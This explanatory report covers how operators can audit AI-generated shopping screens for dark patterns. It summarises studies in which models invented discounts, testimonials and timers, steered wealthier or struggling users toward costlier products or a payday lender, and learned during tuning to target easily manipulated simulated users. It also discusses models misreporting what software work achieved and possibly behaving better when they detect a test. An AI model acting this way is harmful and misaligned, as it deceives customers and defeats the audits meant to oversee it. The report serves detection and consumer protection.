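A stored screen can settle Ana's complaint, but the operator cannot learn from it how many other customers saw a false timer or how often the model will add one next month. To find out, the operator has to test the model together with its instructions, components and data. Researchers have done something similar since 2024 by asking models for ordinary shop pages and counting the unrequested dark patterns.

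### Shop pages made with ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people build pages for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Ten made a product overview and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person produced three versions, first asking for a working page and then twice asking for changes to sell more of the shop's own sneaker or attract more subscribers.

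The researchers kept only conversations with neutral prompts, so the model made the design decisions. Participants could state a business goal but could not mention buttons or colours, tell the model to enlarge or highlight anything, or use words such as "force".

Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no dark pattern. All of the third versions contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts the model made up (18 instances), visual emphasis on the option the shop preferred (17), invented testimonials (11) and limited-time messages (11). There were also two countdown timers like the one in the plan picker.

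Across all 20 conversations, ChatGPT gave one faint warning, that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised moral concerns.

The team also gave the prompts from five of the conversations to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six dark patterns per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash zero to two, compared with one to nine for ChatGPT. Gemini's low count is partly misleading because the model sometimes described changes without making them.

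### A count of 1,080 shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Deception at Scale*, first published as *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model made each part six times with no goals in the instructions, six times with nine business goals such as "Maximize conversion rate", and six times with seven usability rules.

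Of the 1,080 components, 55.8% contained at least one dark pattern and 30.6% contained two or more. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Rates varied far more between parts of the shop than between models. Each row below is based on 72 components.

| Part of the shop | Share with at least one dark pattern |
| --- | --- |
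| Banner with current deals | 100% |
| Membership sign-up | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 81.9% |
| Order tracking | 6.9% |
| Search panel | 5.6% |

About 63% of the dark patterns used the component's look or layout to steer people. The models used colour to encourage a click in 226 cases, for instance with a red button meant to create urgency. In 114 cases they left out important information, such as how the shop would use a customer's email address. Other components forced people to register before continuing, or played on their fear of loss. Some cancellation forms offered only a "Pause Membership" button.

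The 55.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for an operator's own screens. The researchers told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", which partly invites the usual sales tactics. They also judged each component in isolation, although a privacy notice missing from one component might appear elsewhere on a full page. But they excluded JavaScript, so the test could miss dark patterns that depend on movement or timing, such as a working countdown.

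The most recent evidence on models released since then concerns a related task. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on software work such as test reports and release notes. When a request was impossible to fulfil but did not ask for deception, the models recognised the problem and still presented the goal as achievable in 49.88% of cases. When the user explicitly asked for help in misleading someone, they helped in 64.29% of cases. These figures do not measure dark patterns on screens, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models no longer have the problem.

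### Training data and business goals

The usual explanation is that models learn from existing websites, many of which contain dark patterns. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping sites, found them on at least 11.1%. It also found companies selling tools to produce dark patterns. The seller of one plug-in for online shops advertised that it would "create fake orders of the selected products", to make visitors think other people were buying them.

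The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because neither Krauß and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues examined the training data or trained a model without such pages. Chen and colleagues calculate that social pressure, including urgency and claims of popularity, made up 91% of the dark patterns in the 2019 survey but only 14% of those in the components in their own study. This seems to count against the explanation, because the proportions should be closer if the models were simply copying.

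Part of the gap comes from differences in method. The 2019 survey searched mainly for text, so it would have missed colours used to steer users. A single component also has less room for testimonials than a whole page, and the whole pages in the ChatGPT study contained plenty of social pressure. Models may also have learned from marketing advice, not just from the sites themselves. ChatGPT explained its changes to the shoe shop in the language of a marketing guide, citing "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof".

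The evidence on business goals is stronger because Chen and colleagues varied them while keeping everything else the same. Dark patterns appeared in 52.5% of components without stated goals and 68.3% of those with business goals, and their total number rose from 294 to 504. The increase between the first and third shoe-shop pages fits this result, although the later pages had also been through more rounds of changes.

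Business goals therefore make dark patterns more common, but more than half of the components generated without such goals still contained one. An operator that deletes "maximise trial starts" from its instructions removes one cause of dark patterns but still has to measure how many remain.

### Auditing the source of the screens

To estimate how often its system produces dark patterns, an operator or outside auditor can follow five steps.

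1. Define the population, for example every screen with a trial offer that the service shows to EU customers in November.
2. Draw requests at random from real use, with the earlier conversation, device size and language that came with them.
3. Generate a screen for each request with the same model version, instructions, component catalogue and merchant data that customers get.
4. Have reviewers classify each screen under written definitions.
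5. Calculate the rate and a margin of error.

An audit can most easily go wrong at the second step. It should keep prompts that look nonsensical or sensitive, because someone who writes "lost my job, need something cheap" may be the person most susceptible to pressure from a generated screen. Google's preference study dropped such prompts, which is reasonable for a study of what people like. Real requests contain personal data, so the auditor should work inside the operator's systems or remove names first.

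Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting* proposes a similar audit of tools that build interfaces from plain-language requests. It would test three tools with four kinds of prompt (neutral, business-oriented, creative and deliberately manipulative), generating 50 designs for each combination, or 600 in all. The manipulative prompts include a request for a cancellation flow that makes leaving as hard as possible. Their results show what a tool will do for a dishonest company, but should be excluded from estimates of how often dark patterns appear in ordinary use.

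Lin would have software flag suspicious designs and people review only those. This saves work but underestimates the rate of dark patterns, because nobody reviews the ones the software misses. The auditor also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged screens.

Some dark patterns do more harm than others, so Lin proposes a severity score. A guilt-inducing decline button counts 1, hidden terms in faint text count 3, and a free trial that becomes paid without warning counts 5. A tool's score is the total for all its patterns. A tool with ten guilt-inducing buttons would score the same as one with two such free trials, although most customers would surely prefer the buttons. An operator that uses such a score should also publish the number of patterns at each level.

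### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen screens and find no dark patterns, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 3,000 screens are clean is (1 − p)^3000. This chance is about 5% when p is 0.001, so at any higher rate the reviewers would have found at least one dark pattern more than 95% of the time. When reviewers find none, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of screens checked.

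| Screens checked, none with a dark pattern | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | Bad screens a day this allows, at a million screens a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the reviewers instead find 60 bad screens among the 3,000, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. At a million screens a day, that means about 15,000 to 25,000 bad ones.

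An auditor can learn very little about the screens that matter most from a sample across the whole service. If 3% of screens lead to a purchase, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about 90 of them. Even if none of those 90 has a dark pattern, the rate could still be as high as 3.3%, or nearly 1,000 purchase screens with dark patterns a day. The auditor should therefore sample purchase, consent and cancellation screens separately, and in larger numbers than their share of traffic would suggest.

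The calculation also assumes that the screens are independent. Ten screens for each of 300 requests are less informative than one screen for each of 3,000 requests. If a false timer appears only when someone asks for "the best deal today", repeating the other requests will never reveal it. In the worst case, the repeats add nothing and the upper bound is 1%, the same as for 300 screens.

Reviewers also miss some dark patterns. If they catch only half, and find none in a sample of 3,000 screens, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 bad screens a day. The auditor can measure the share they catch by slipping known bad screens into the queue. If the reviewers catch 45 out of 50, they are finding about 90%.

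### When reviewers disagree

Four people with a background in interaction design labelled the components for Chen and colleagues, and at first they often disagreed. They discussed the difficult cases, wrote a handbook with narrower definitions and reached an average agreement of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A dark pattern counted only if at least two of the four had identified it.

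Good agreement shows that the reviewers applied the same definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions are right. The handbook might count a bright green "Start free trial" button as manipulation by colour, while many customers would see it as an ordinary button. Colour accounted for more than a fifth of all the dark patterns in the study, so a stricter definition could have produced a noticeably lower rate.

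The researchers often could not judge a component by its appearance alone, so they asked each model to explain its design and say when the component would appear. This exposed, for example, sign-up windows that would interrupt shoppers and could not be closed. But a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its design, and Chen and colleagues accept that asking for one may have influenced what the models produced. An auditor of a live service has better evidence in the merchant's data, which, unlike a picture, can show whether the trial offer really ends in ten minutes.

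To account for borderline cases, the auditor can report both the share of screens that all reviewers object to and the share that at least one objects to. If all reviewers object to 12 of 3,000 screens and at least one objects to 60, the rates are 0.4% and 2%. Publishing both lets a regulator apply its own definition, such as one based on a legal blacklist.

Reviewers should also know which dark patterns people tend to overlook. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and gave tasks to 29 people and five AI agents. Both groups avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing buttons and fake popularity claims more than 85% of the time. Trained reviewers should do better, because the participants were trying to finish a task. But the known bad screens used to test reviewers should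 still include plenty of hidden prices and confusing tick boxes, because obvious examples would overstate the reviewers' skill.

### Automated detectors and the base rate

Reviewing 30,000 screens by hand is slow, so operators will want software to do most of it. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) describes UMBRA, a detector for cookie consent banners that reads the text, examines the layout, clicks through the choices and monitors which cookies the site sets. It reached 99% accuracy on a set of banners that people had labelled, and its developers then ran it on 14,000 websites. Because it monitors cookies after making a choice, it can catch a site that sets them after the visitor has refused.

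Cookie banners are a narrow test, because a plan picker can go wrong in many more ways. Accuracy is also a poor measure when dark patterns are rare, since a program that approves every screen is 98% accurate if 2% of screens have them.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad screens the detector flags, and specificity is the share of good screens it lets through. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and checks 10,000 screens, of which 2% are bad.

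| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad screens | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good screens | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged screens, or about 27%, actually contain dark patterns. The detector correctly passes most screens without dark patterns, but there are so many such screens that its false alarms outnumber its correct warnings.

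Published test results can overstate how reliable a detector's warnings will be where dark patterns are rare. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 91% of the pages its detector flagged contained dark patterns, and that the detector found 88% of the pages that had them. Half of the 2,100 test pages contained dark patterns, so these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the pages without them. At the same error rates, if only 2% of pages contained dark patterns, about 17% of its warnings would be correct.

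Pandey's detector also misses dark patterns that lie several clicks deep, and purely visual tricks that do not show up in the page's structure. It can mistake a slow network for a deliberate delay. Its language model was trained on phrases collected up to 2024, and Pandey expects it to get worse as wording changes.

An auditor can still use an imperfect detector to estimate how many screens contain dark patterns by correcting for its errors. In the table, the detector flags 6.7% of screens. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% sensitivity minus the 5%) gives the true rate of 2%. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If the real false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of only 0.8%. The auditor therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on a large, recent sample of the operator's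 own screens, labeled by people.

Some screens don't give a detector enough information to judge them. *Design and Development of a Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Irmak, 2026) describes a framework that combines fixed rules with a language model and sorts findings into confirmed, potential and impossible to evaluate. For instance, a detector cannot tell from a screenshot of the plan picker whether the decline button works. An audit that counts such cases as passes will report too low a rate of dark patterns.

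### AI agents as auditors

A detector that examines one image at a time will miss a cancellation process that is difficult only when all its screens are taken together, but an AI agent can click through every screen. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested such agents on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California's privacy law lets people request their data from these companies, usually through an online form.

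The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 456 working websites from the state's register of data brokers. A person in California recorded the screen while going through each site's request process, stopping just before the final submission. Annotators then assessed whether the process violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it hindered the user. One of their examples is a policy that invites requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address, while the only working form is behind a link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information".

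An agent then followed the same procedure, and the researchers compared its findings with the human labels. With the best of several prompts, it detected dark patterns well and explained them accurately for several kinds of obstruction. This result may somewhat overstate the agent's performance, because the researchers chose the prompt using the same 100 sites. They then ran the agent on the remaining sites to estimate how common dark patterns were.

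The agent failed in three ways. It was poor at judging visual emphasis, so it could overlook a faint or badly placed option. It sometimes guessed a form's location instead of following the links on the page. It often could not finish because a bot check blocked it or it filled in a form incompletely. Sun and colleagues conclude that such audits still benefit from human oversight.

An operator testing its own service can remove one of these obstacles by switching off the tests that screen out bots. The agent's weakness in judging visual emphasis matters more for the plan picker, where the typical fault is a price in pale grey. The operator can use its layout checks to catch that fault, and use the agent to follow the steps and read the wording.

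Agents can also fall for the dark patterns they are supposed to find. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns. The patterns steered agents to the unwanted result in more than 70% of cases, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Guo and colleagues found a smaller gap between people and agents, who made many of the same mistakes.

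The operator can use this weakness to test a screen by telling an agent to compare plans without subscribing, then checking on the server whether a trial has started. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the design. If the agent has started a trial, the operator has a reason to inspect the screen. However, agents and people can differ so much that the agent's failure rate is not a reliable estimate of customers' failure rate.

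### Behaviour under test and after updates

An audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way during testing as it does with customers. Models can sometimes detect a test from clues such as an invented company name, a tidy list of similar requests or an instruction to explain the design. A model that detects a test may produce fewer dark patterns, in which case the audit would understate how often customers encounter them.

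The operator can reduce this risk by taking the sample from stored live screens, which the model generated without any sign of a test. It can also compare test screens with live ones. If 6 of 3,000 test screens contain a dark pattern but 30 of 3,000 live screens do, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The model may have detected the test, or the test requests may have differed from those of real users. In either case, the operator should rely on the live figure.

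The operator can't use live screens to check a new model before its release, but can run the same requests through the old and new versions and compare the results. The sample has to be large. If the rate of bad screens rises from 1% to 2%, a test with 3,000 screens per version would find about 30 from the old version and 60 from the new one, which is clear evidence of a change. With 300 screens per version, the counts would be about 3 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

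The operator should also repeat the test when the instructions, components or merchant's data feed change, because these changes can affect the rate as much as a new model can. If the developer can update the model without notice, the operator should also repeat the test on a schedule.

### How well instructions work

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to produce dark patterns. Chen and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 generated 216 new components for six parts of a shop. The table compares the results with those for the same models and parts in the first experiment. Each row is based on 72 components.

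| Instruction | Share with at least one dark pattern |
| --- | --- |
| No added instruction | 54.2% |
| Seven usability rules, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks | 56.9% |
| "Avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" | 48.6% |
| Six rules that describe what counts as deceptive | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent | 38.9% |

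The last set of rules did best, possibly because it gave the models something specific to do. One rule requires the design to disclose what data it collects, which addresses the missing privacy notices. Given the rule on informed consent, a model labelled a product button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". Usability rules can work against the customer, because a model can satisfy a requirement for "high visibility" with a garish sales banner.

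The evidence for these gains is weak because the differences between the five rows were not statistically significant. For the best instruction, a rough 95% interval runs from a 1-point increase in dark patterns to a 31-point decrease. The effect also depended on the model. With the twelve rules, Gemini's count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. An operator's instructions may therefore work for one model but not another.

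Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in software tasks. Adding a reminder to the prompt substantially reduced deceptive answers but did not eliminate them. Guard models, which are separate programs that screen requests, missed many requests that openly asked for deception. A guard model would help even less with the plan picker, because the user's request for a comparison is innocent and the timer appears only in the answer.

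Asking a model to repair a finished page is no more reliable. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases when told to make a page less manipulative, and it sometimes added new dark patterns. The operator therefore has to check a repaired screen as if it were new.

Even the best set of instructions in the experiment left dark patterns in more than a third of the components. Good instructions are still worth having because they take almost no effort to write, and the operator should also remove sales targets from them.

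### Checking screens before customers see them

The operator can also run a detector on every live screen and replace any it flags with a fixed page. Suppose the service generates 30,000 trial offers a day, 2% of them contain a dark pattern, and the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It would flag 540 of the 600 bad screens and miss 60, and it would also flag 1,470 good ones.

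In an audit, so many false alarms would waste the reviewers' time. Here they do much less harm, because the customer just gets a plain list of plans with the correct prices. The operator can therefore make the detector stricter than an auditor would, so that it misses fewer dark patterns but raises more false alarms. Speed matters more here, because the customer is waiting. Pandey's detector took 2.4 seconds per page, which is short compared with the minute or more that Google's system often needed to generate a page, but noticeable in an ordinary chat.

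The detector becomes less trustworthy if the operator also uses it to improve the model. Developers who adjust the instructions until fewer screens are flagged may end up with dark patterns that the detector does not recognise, in which case the drop in flagged screens does not mean customers are better off. People should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of the screens that pass. In this example about 0.2% of those are bad, so a monthly sample of 3,000 should contain about six. If the reviewers find 20, the detector is missing far more than the operator thought.

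## Detecting manipulation that appears only across many users

A detector and a team of reviewers could pass every plan picker and still miss manipulation that only a comparison of many screens can reveal. Suppose the picker offers a standard plan at 14.99 a month and a premium plan at 20.99. The prices are legible, the wording is accurate, and one plan is already selected, which the user can change with a tap. A reviewer would have little reason to object to either default. But if the model preselects premium more often for people who usually accept its first suggestion, they will tend to pay more than others who asked the same question.

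*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a similar problem with a shopping assistant that asks a question before it recommends a product. A language model playing the buyer chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a targeted one. In an assessment of 20 targeted conversations, every recommendation was rated consistent with the customer's answers, although none of the conversations covered the trade-off between the products. Someone reading those conversations one by one would have found nothing wrong with the recommendations.

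### How tuning for sales can produce steering

Such manipulation can arise without anyone planning it. Developers can tune a model by scoring the screens it generates and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. The example below shows possible results for 100 screens when the score is revenue. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone who signs up takes the preselected plan.

| Customers | Preselected plan | Sign-ups | Monthly revenue |
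| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who compare plans | Standard | 10 | 149.90 |
| People who compare plans | Premium | 7 | 146.93 |
| People who accept the first suggestion | Standard | 10 | 149.90 |
| People who accept the first suggestion | Premium | 10 | 209.90 |

Preselecting the standard plan earns slightly more from people who compare plans, because some of them leave if they find the more expensive one selected. Preselecting premium earns 40% more from people who accept the first suggestion, because they sign up either way. A model that can use past conversations to tell the two groups apart will learn to show them different screens, even though the operator asked only for revenue. Tuning on clicks or time spent could have a similar effect, such as favouring alarming headings for anxious users or repeated follow-up questions for lonely ones.

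In experiments, models have learned to manipulate or deceive simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with the rest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Neither experiment measured how often this happens in commercial products.

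Removing sales from the score would not fully solve the problem. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that training a model to give answers people rate as helpful can also teach it to flatter them.

### Steering and helpful adaptation

Different users often want different screens. A family of five may need the premium plan because it allows more simultaneous streams, and preselecting it saves them a step. But the model is steering the user if it preselects the more expensive plan only because that user can afford it or is unlikely to object.

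The best evidence on the difference comes from *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 13 models the same requests on behalf of 32 invented users, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users without being told to. The effect was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, where the gap was $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

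Those gaps alone do not prove harm, because wealthier travellers may prefer a better seat. The researchers therefore also had the users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, which is hard to call helpful when both groups had stated the same goal. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap on this request was only about $20, so most of their earlier gap may have come from guessing at unstated preferences. A numerical price limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models.

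Hiding a sensitive detail from the model may not help. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked financial information, the gaps largely disappeared, but when they blocked employment information instead, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%, probably because the model relied more on the remaining financial details. The models could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase.

An operator's instruction can cause a similar gap without mentioning the groups affected. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour sponsored airlines, whose tickets cost nearly twice as much. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose details suggested high status and 48.6% of those whose details suggested low status. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it to both groups at nearly the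 same rate. Because the instruction did not mention status, an auditor who read only the instructions would have found the sponsorship but not the unequal treatment.

Poorer users face a different risk. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication of that work, reports that two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial difficulty in all 200 trials.

### How much steering could matter

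Dark patterns can greatly increase sign-ups. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. With a neutral choice, 11.3% accepted. With mild dark patterns, such as a button reading "Accept and continue (recommended)" beside one reading "Other options", 25.8% did. Aggressive dark patterns, which made people go through several more screens before they could refuse, raised the figure to 41.9%. When the screens contained dark patterns, the plan's price made no significant difference to acceptance.

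In a second experiment, hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective tactics, but messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups. A fake countdown timer may therefore do less harm than a hidden price. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) likewise found that hiding options behind an extra click changed more decisions than purely visual tricks did.

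Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns. A system can therefore harm one group more than another even when it shows everyone the same screen, and an audit that compares only screens would miss this.

The most relevant experiment on AI assistants is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers randomly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot.

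| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Ranked high in search results | 22.4% |
| Placed first in the chatbot's carousel, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Wording mattered far more than order, so an audit of plan pickers that recorded only which plan came first would miss most of an effect like this one. But because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, the results show what a model can do on request, not what an ordinary assistant does. The books were also free, and people may resist more when spending their own money.

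There is weaker evidence that a model becomes much more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to each person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 900-person debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without such details. Because both the debater and the information differed, that comparison can't isolate the effect of personalisation. In a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), with 76,977 people, extra training for persuasion and better prompts increased persuasion more than personalisation did. The donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) raised more money when personalised in one experiment but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not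 Told* (2026) notes that several large studies found little benefit from personalisation over a strong generic message.

These small effects are reassuring about tailored arguments, but a plan picker can also steer people by changing which plans it offers and preselects, which the persuasion studies did not test. Researchers have measured dark patterns in generated pages, differences in recommendations between user profiles, and a chatbot's effect on purchases within a fixed interface. None tested whether a model gives different people different layouts and whether those layouts change what people buy. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning real customers to personalised or unpersonalised plan pickers, then comparing what they paid and how many later cancelled.

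*Just Ask for a Table* offers some evidence that format matters. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, ten open models recommended the sponsored option in 1.0% of cases, compared with 46.9% without the request. A plan picker that shows all the plans side by side might have a similar benefit, although asking for a table did not reliably stop models from promoting a harmful loan.

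### What users notice

Users are unlikely to detect steering on their own. In the e-book experiment, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and only 14.6% did when it was also concealing the attempt.

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 pairs of chatbot answers, with one manipulative and one neutral answer in each pair. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot posed as an authority, pushed a brand or pried into private matters. They often missed flattery and needlessly long answers, which resembled normal chatbot behaviour, and a few preferred the manipulative answer because it was comforting or convenient. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

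The sample was small and young, and participants saw a neutral answer for comparison, which should have made manipulation easier to spot. A user of the plan picker sees only one screen, so even an alert user cannot know that someone else received a different default.

### A paired test of the plan picker

Suppose the operator compares stored screens from two groups of customers. The model preselected the premium option on 31% of 10,000 screens for people who usually accept the first suggestion, and on 24% of 10,000 screens for people who usually compare options. The gap of 7 percentage points has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69/10,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/10,000), or about 0.63 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 8.2 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 300 screens per group, the interval would run from about 0 to 14 points, and the operator could not rule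 out chance.

If a million people in the first group used the picker each month, 70,000 more of them would see premium preselected than if the model treated them like the second group. If one in ten of those people paid for premium when they would otherwise have chosen standard, together they would pay an extra 42,000 a month.

The gap could still arise without any steering. Suppose only premium includes some live sport, so the model preselects it for 45% of requests that mention sport and 10% of the rest, whoever is asking. If one group mentions sport more often than the other, that difference could account for the whole gap.

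| Group | Requests that mention sport | Premium preselected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually accept the first suggestion | 60% | 0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 10% = 31% |
| Usually compare | 40% | 0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 10% = 24% |

A paired test can rule this out. The auditor sends each request from two profiles that differ in one respect and compares the screens. Economists have long used this method to detect discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

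For the plan picker, the operator could take 10,000 real requests and run each one twice, once with a history of accepting suggestions and once with a history of comparing plans. If differences in the requests caused the original gap, the gap will disappear. The results might instead look like this:

| | Comparing profile gets premium | Comparing profile gets standard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
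| Accepting profile gets premium | 1,600 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Accepting profile gets standard | 800 | 6,100 | 6,900 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The gap is again 7 points, and this time the requests cannot explain it. In 800 pairs the difference went the other way, so one pair of contrasting screenshots proves very little. Models' answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent the same shopping questions to three AI services three times each. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service, some of the three answers called a product "best" and others did not. The auditor should therefore also run pairs with identical profiles, where the differences should balance out.

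The auditor should hold the device, language, location and merchant's data constant, and send both requests at nearly the same time in case prices change. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) warns that changing one detail in a prompt, such as a price, can alter what the model infers about details the prompt leaves out. A model might infer that someone who accepts suggestions quickly has a large family, so both profiles should state the same household size, budget and interests.

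The default is only one of the things to compare.

| Feature | What to measure | What could mislead the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | How often the model preselects the dearer plan | Only one plan may meet the request |
| Order | Average position of the cheapest suitable plan, counting missing plans separately | On a phone, second place may be off the screen |
| Price | Whether the same plan costs both users the same, and the average price of the plans shown | The merchant may have changed its prices between requests |
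| Wording | How often "recommended" or "most popular" appears beside the dearer plan | A list of words misses subtler persuasion, so reviewers should also compare screens without knowing the profiles |

The auditor should choose these measures before looking at the results. An auditor who checks 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold will find one "significant" difference on average, even when the model treats everyone alike. Software errors can affect the results more than chance does. *Just Ask for a Table* reports three initially unnoticed errors in its own replication, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points.

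Once the auditor has established that the profile causes the gap, the operator can test whether the adaptation helps users by repeating the test with the request "Which is the cheapest plan with live football?" If the model still preselects premium more often for the accepting profile when standard would do, the adaptation is not meeting a need. For open requests, the operator can check whether premium offers something the user's history shows they want, and whether customers who received it by default later downgrade or cancel more often.

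The choice of groups also limits what an audit can find. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can make anyone vulnerable for a time. An operator that compares only age groups and regions could miss a model that steers people who have just lost their jobs.

### Who can run the test

The operator is in the best position to detect this manipulation, because it has users' histories and the stored screens and can run the same request with a different profile. However, it may profit from treating groups differently and prefer not to look for the difference. It may also lack data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR restricts, and so be unable to compare users directly by those traits.

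Outsiders can create test accounts and control exactly what each profile contains, but these accounts have short, artificial histories, so they may not trigger steering that depends on months of real conversation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions, which suited their question but could not reveal differences based on a user's history. They also compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's developer interface, which is easier to test on a large scale. For identical questions, the two shared only 12.0% of their displayed source sites on average, so results from the developer interface may not represent what customers see.

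Many services' terms also forbid false account details or automated use, and an operator can close accounts it catches breaking them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a crime under the main computer-hacking law merely by breaking such terms. The ruling does not prevent a company from blocking researchers or suing them for breach of contract.

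Users can instead share their screens through a browser extension, which gives researchers real histories and the pages people actually saw. But volunteers are rarely typical customers, and their screens can reveal private matters. They also ask different questions, so their screens may differ for that reason alone unless the researchers have everyone type the same request. Even then, the volunteers differ in many other respects, which makes it hard to tell why their screens differ. Operators can also object to this method, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were sharing the political adverts they saw.

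Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, but only from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. The additional duties apply from January 2027. Article 40 does not cover smaller assistants.

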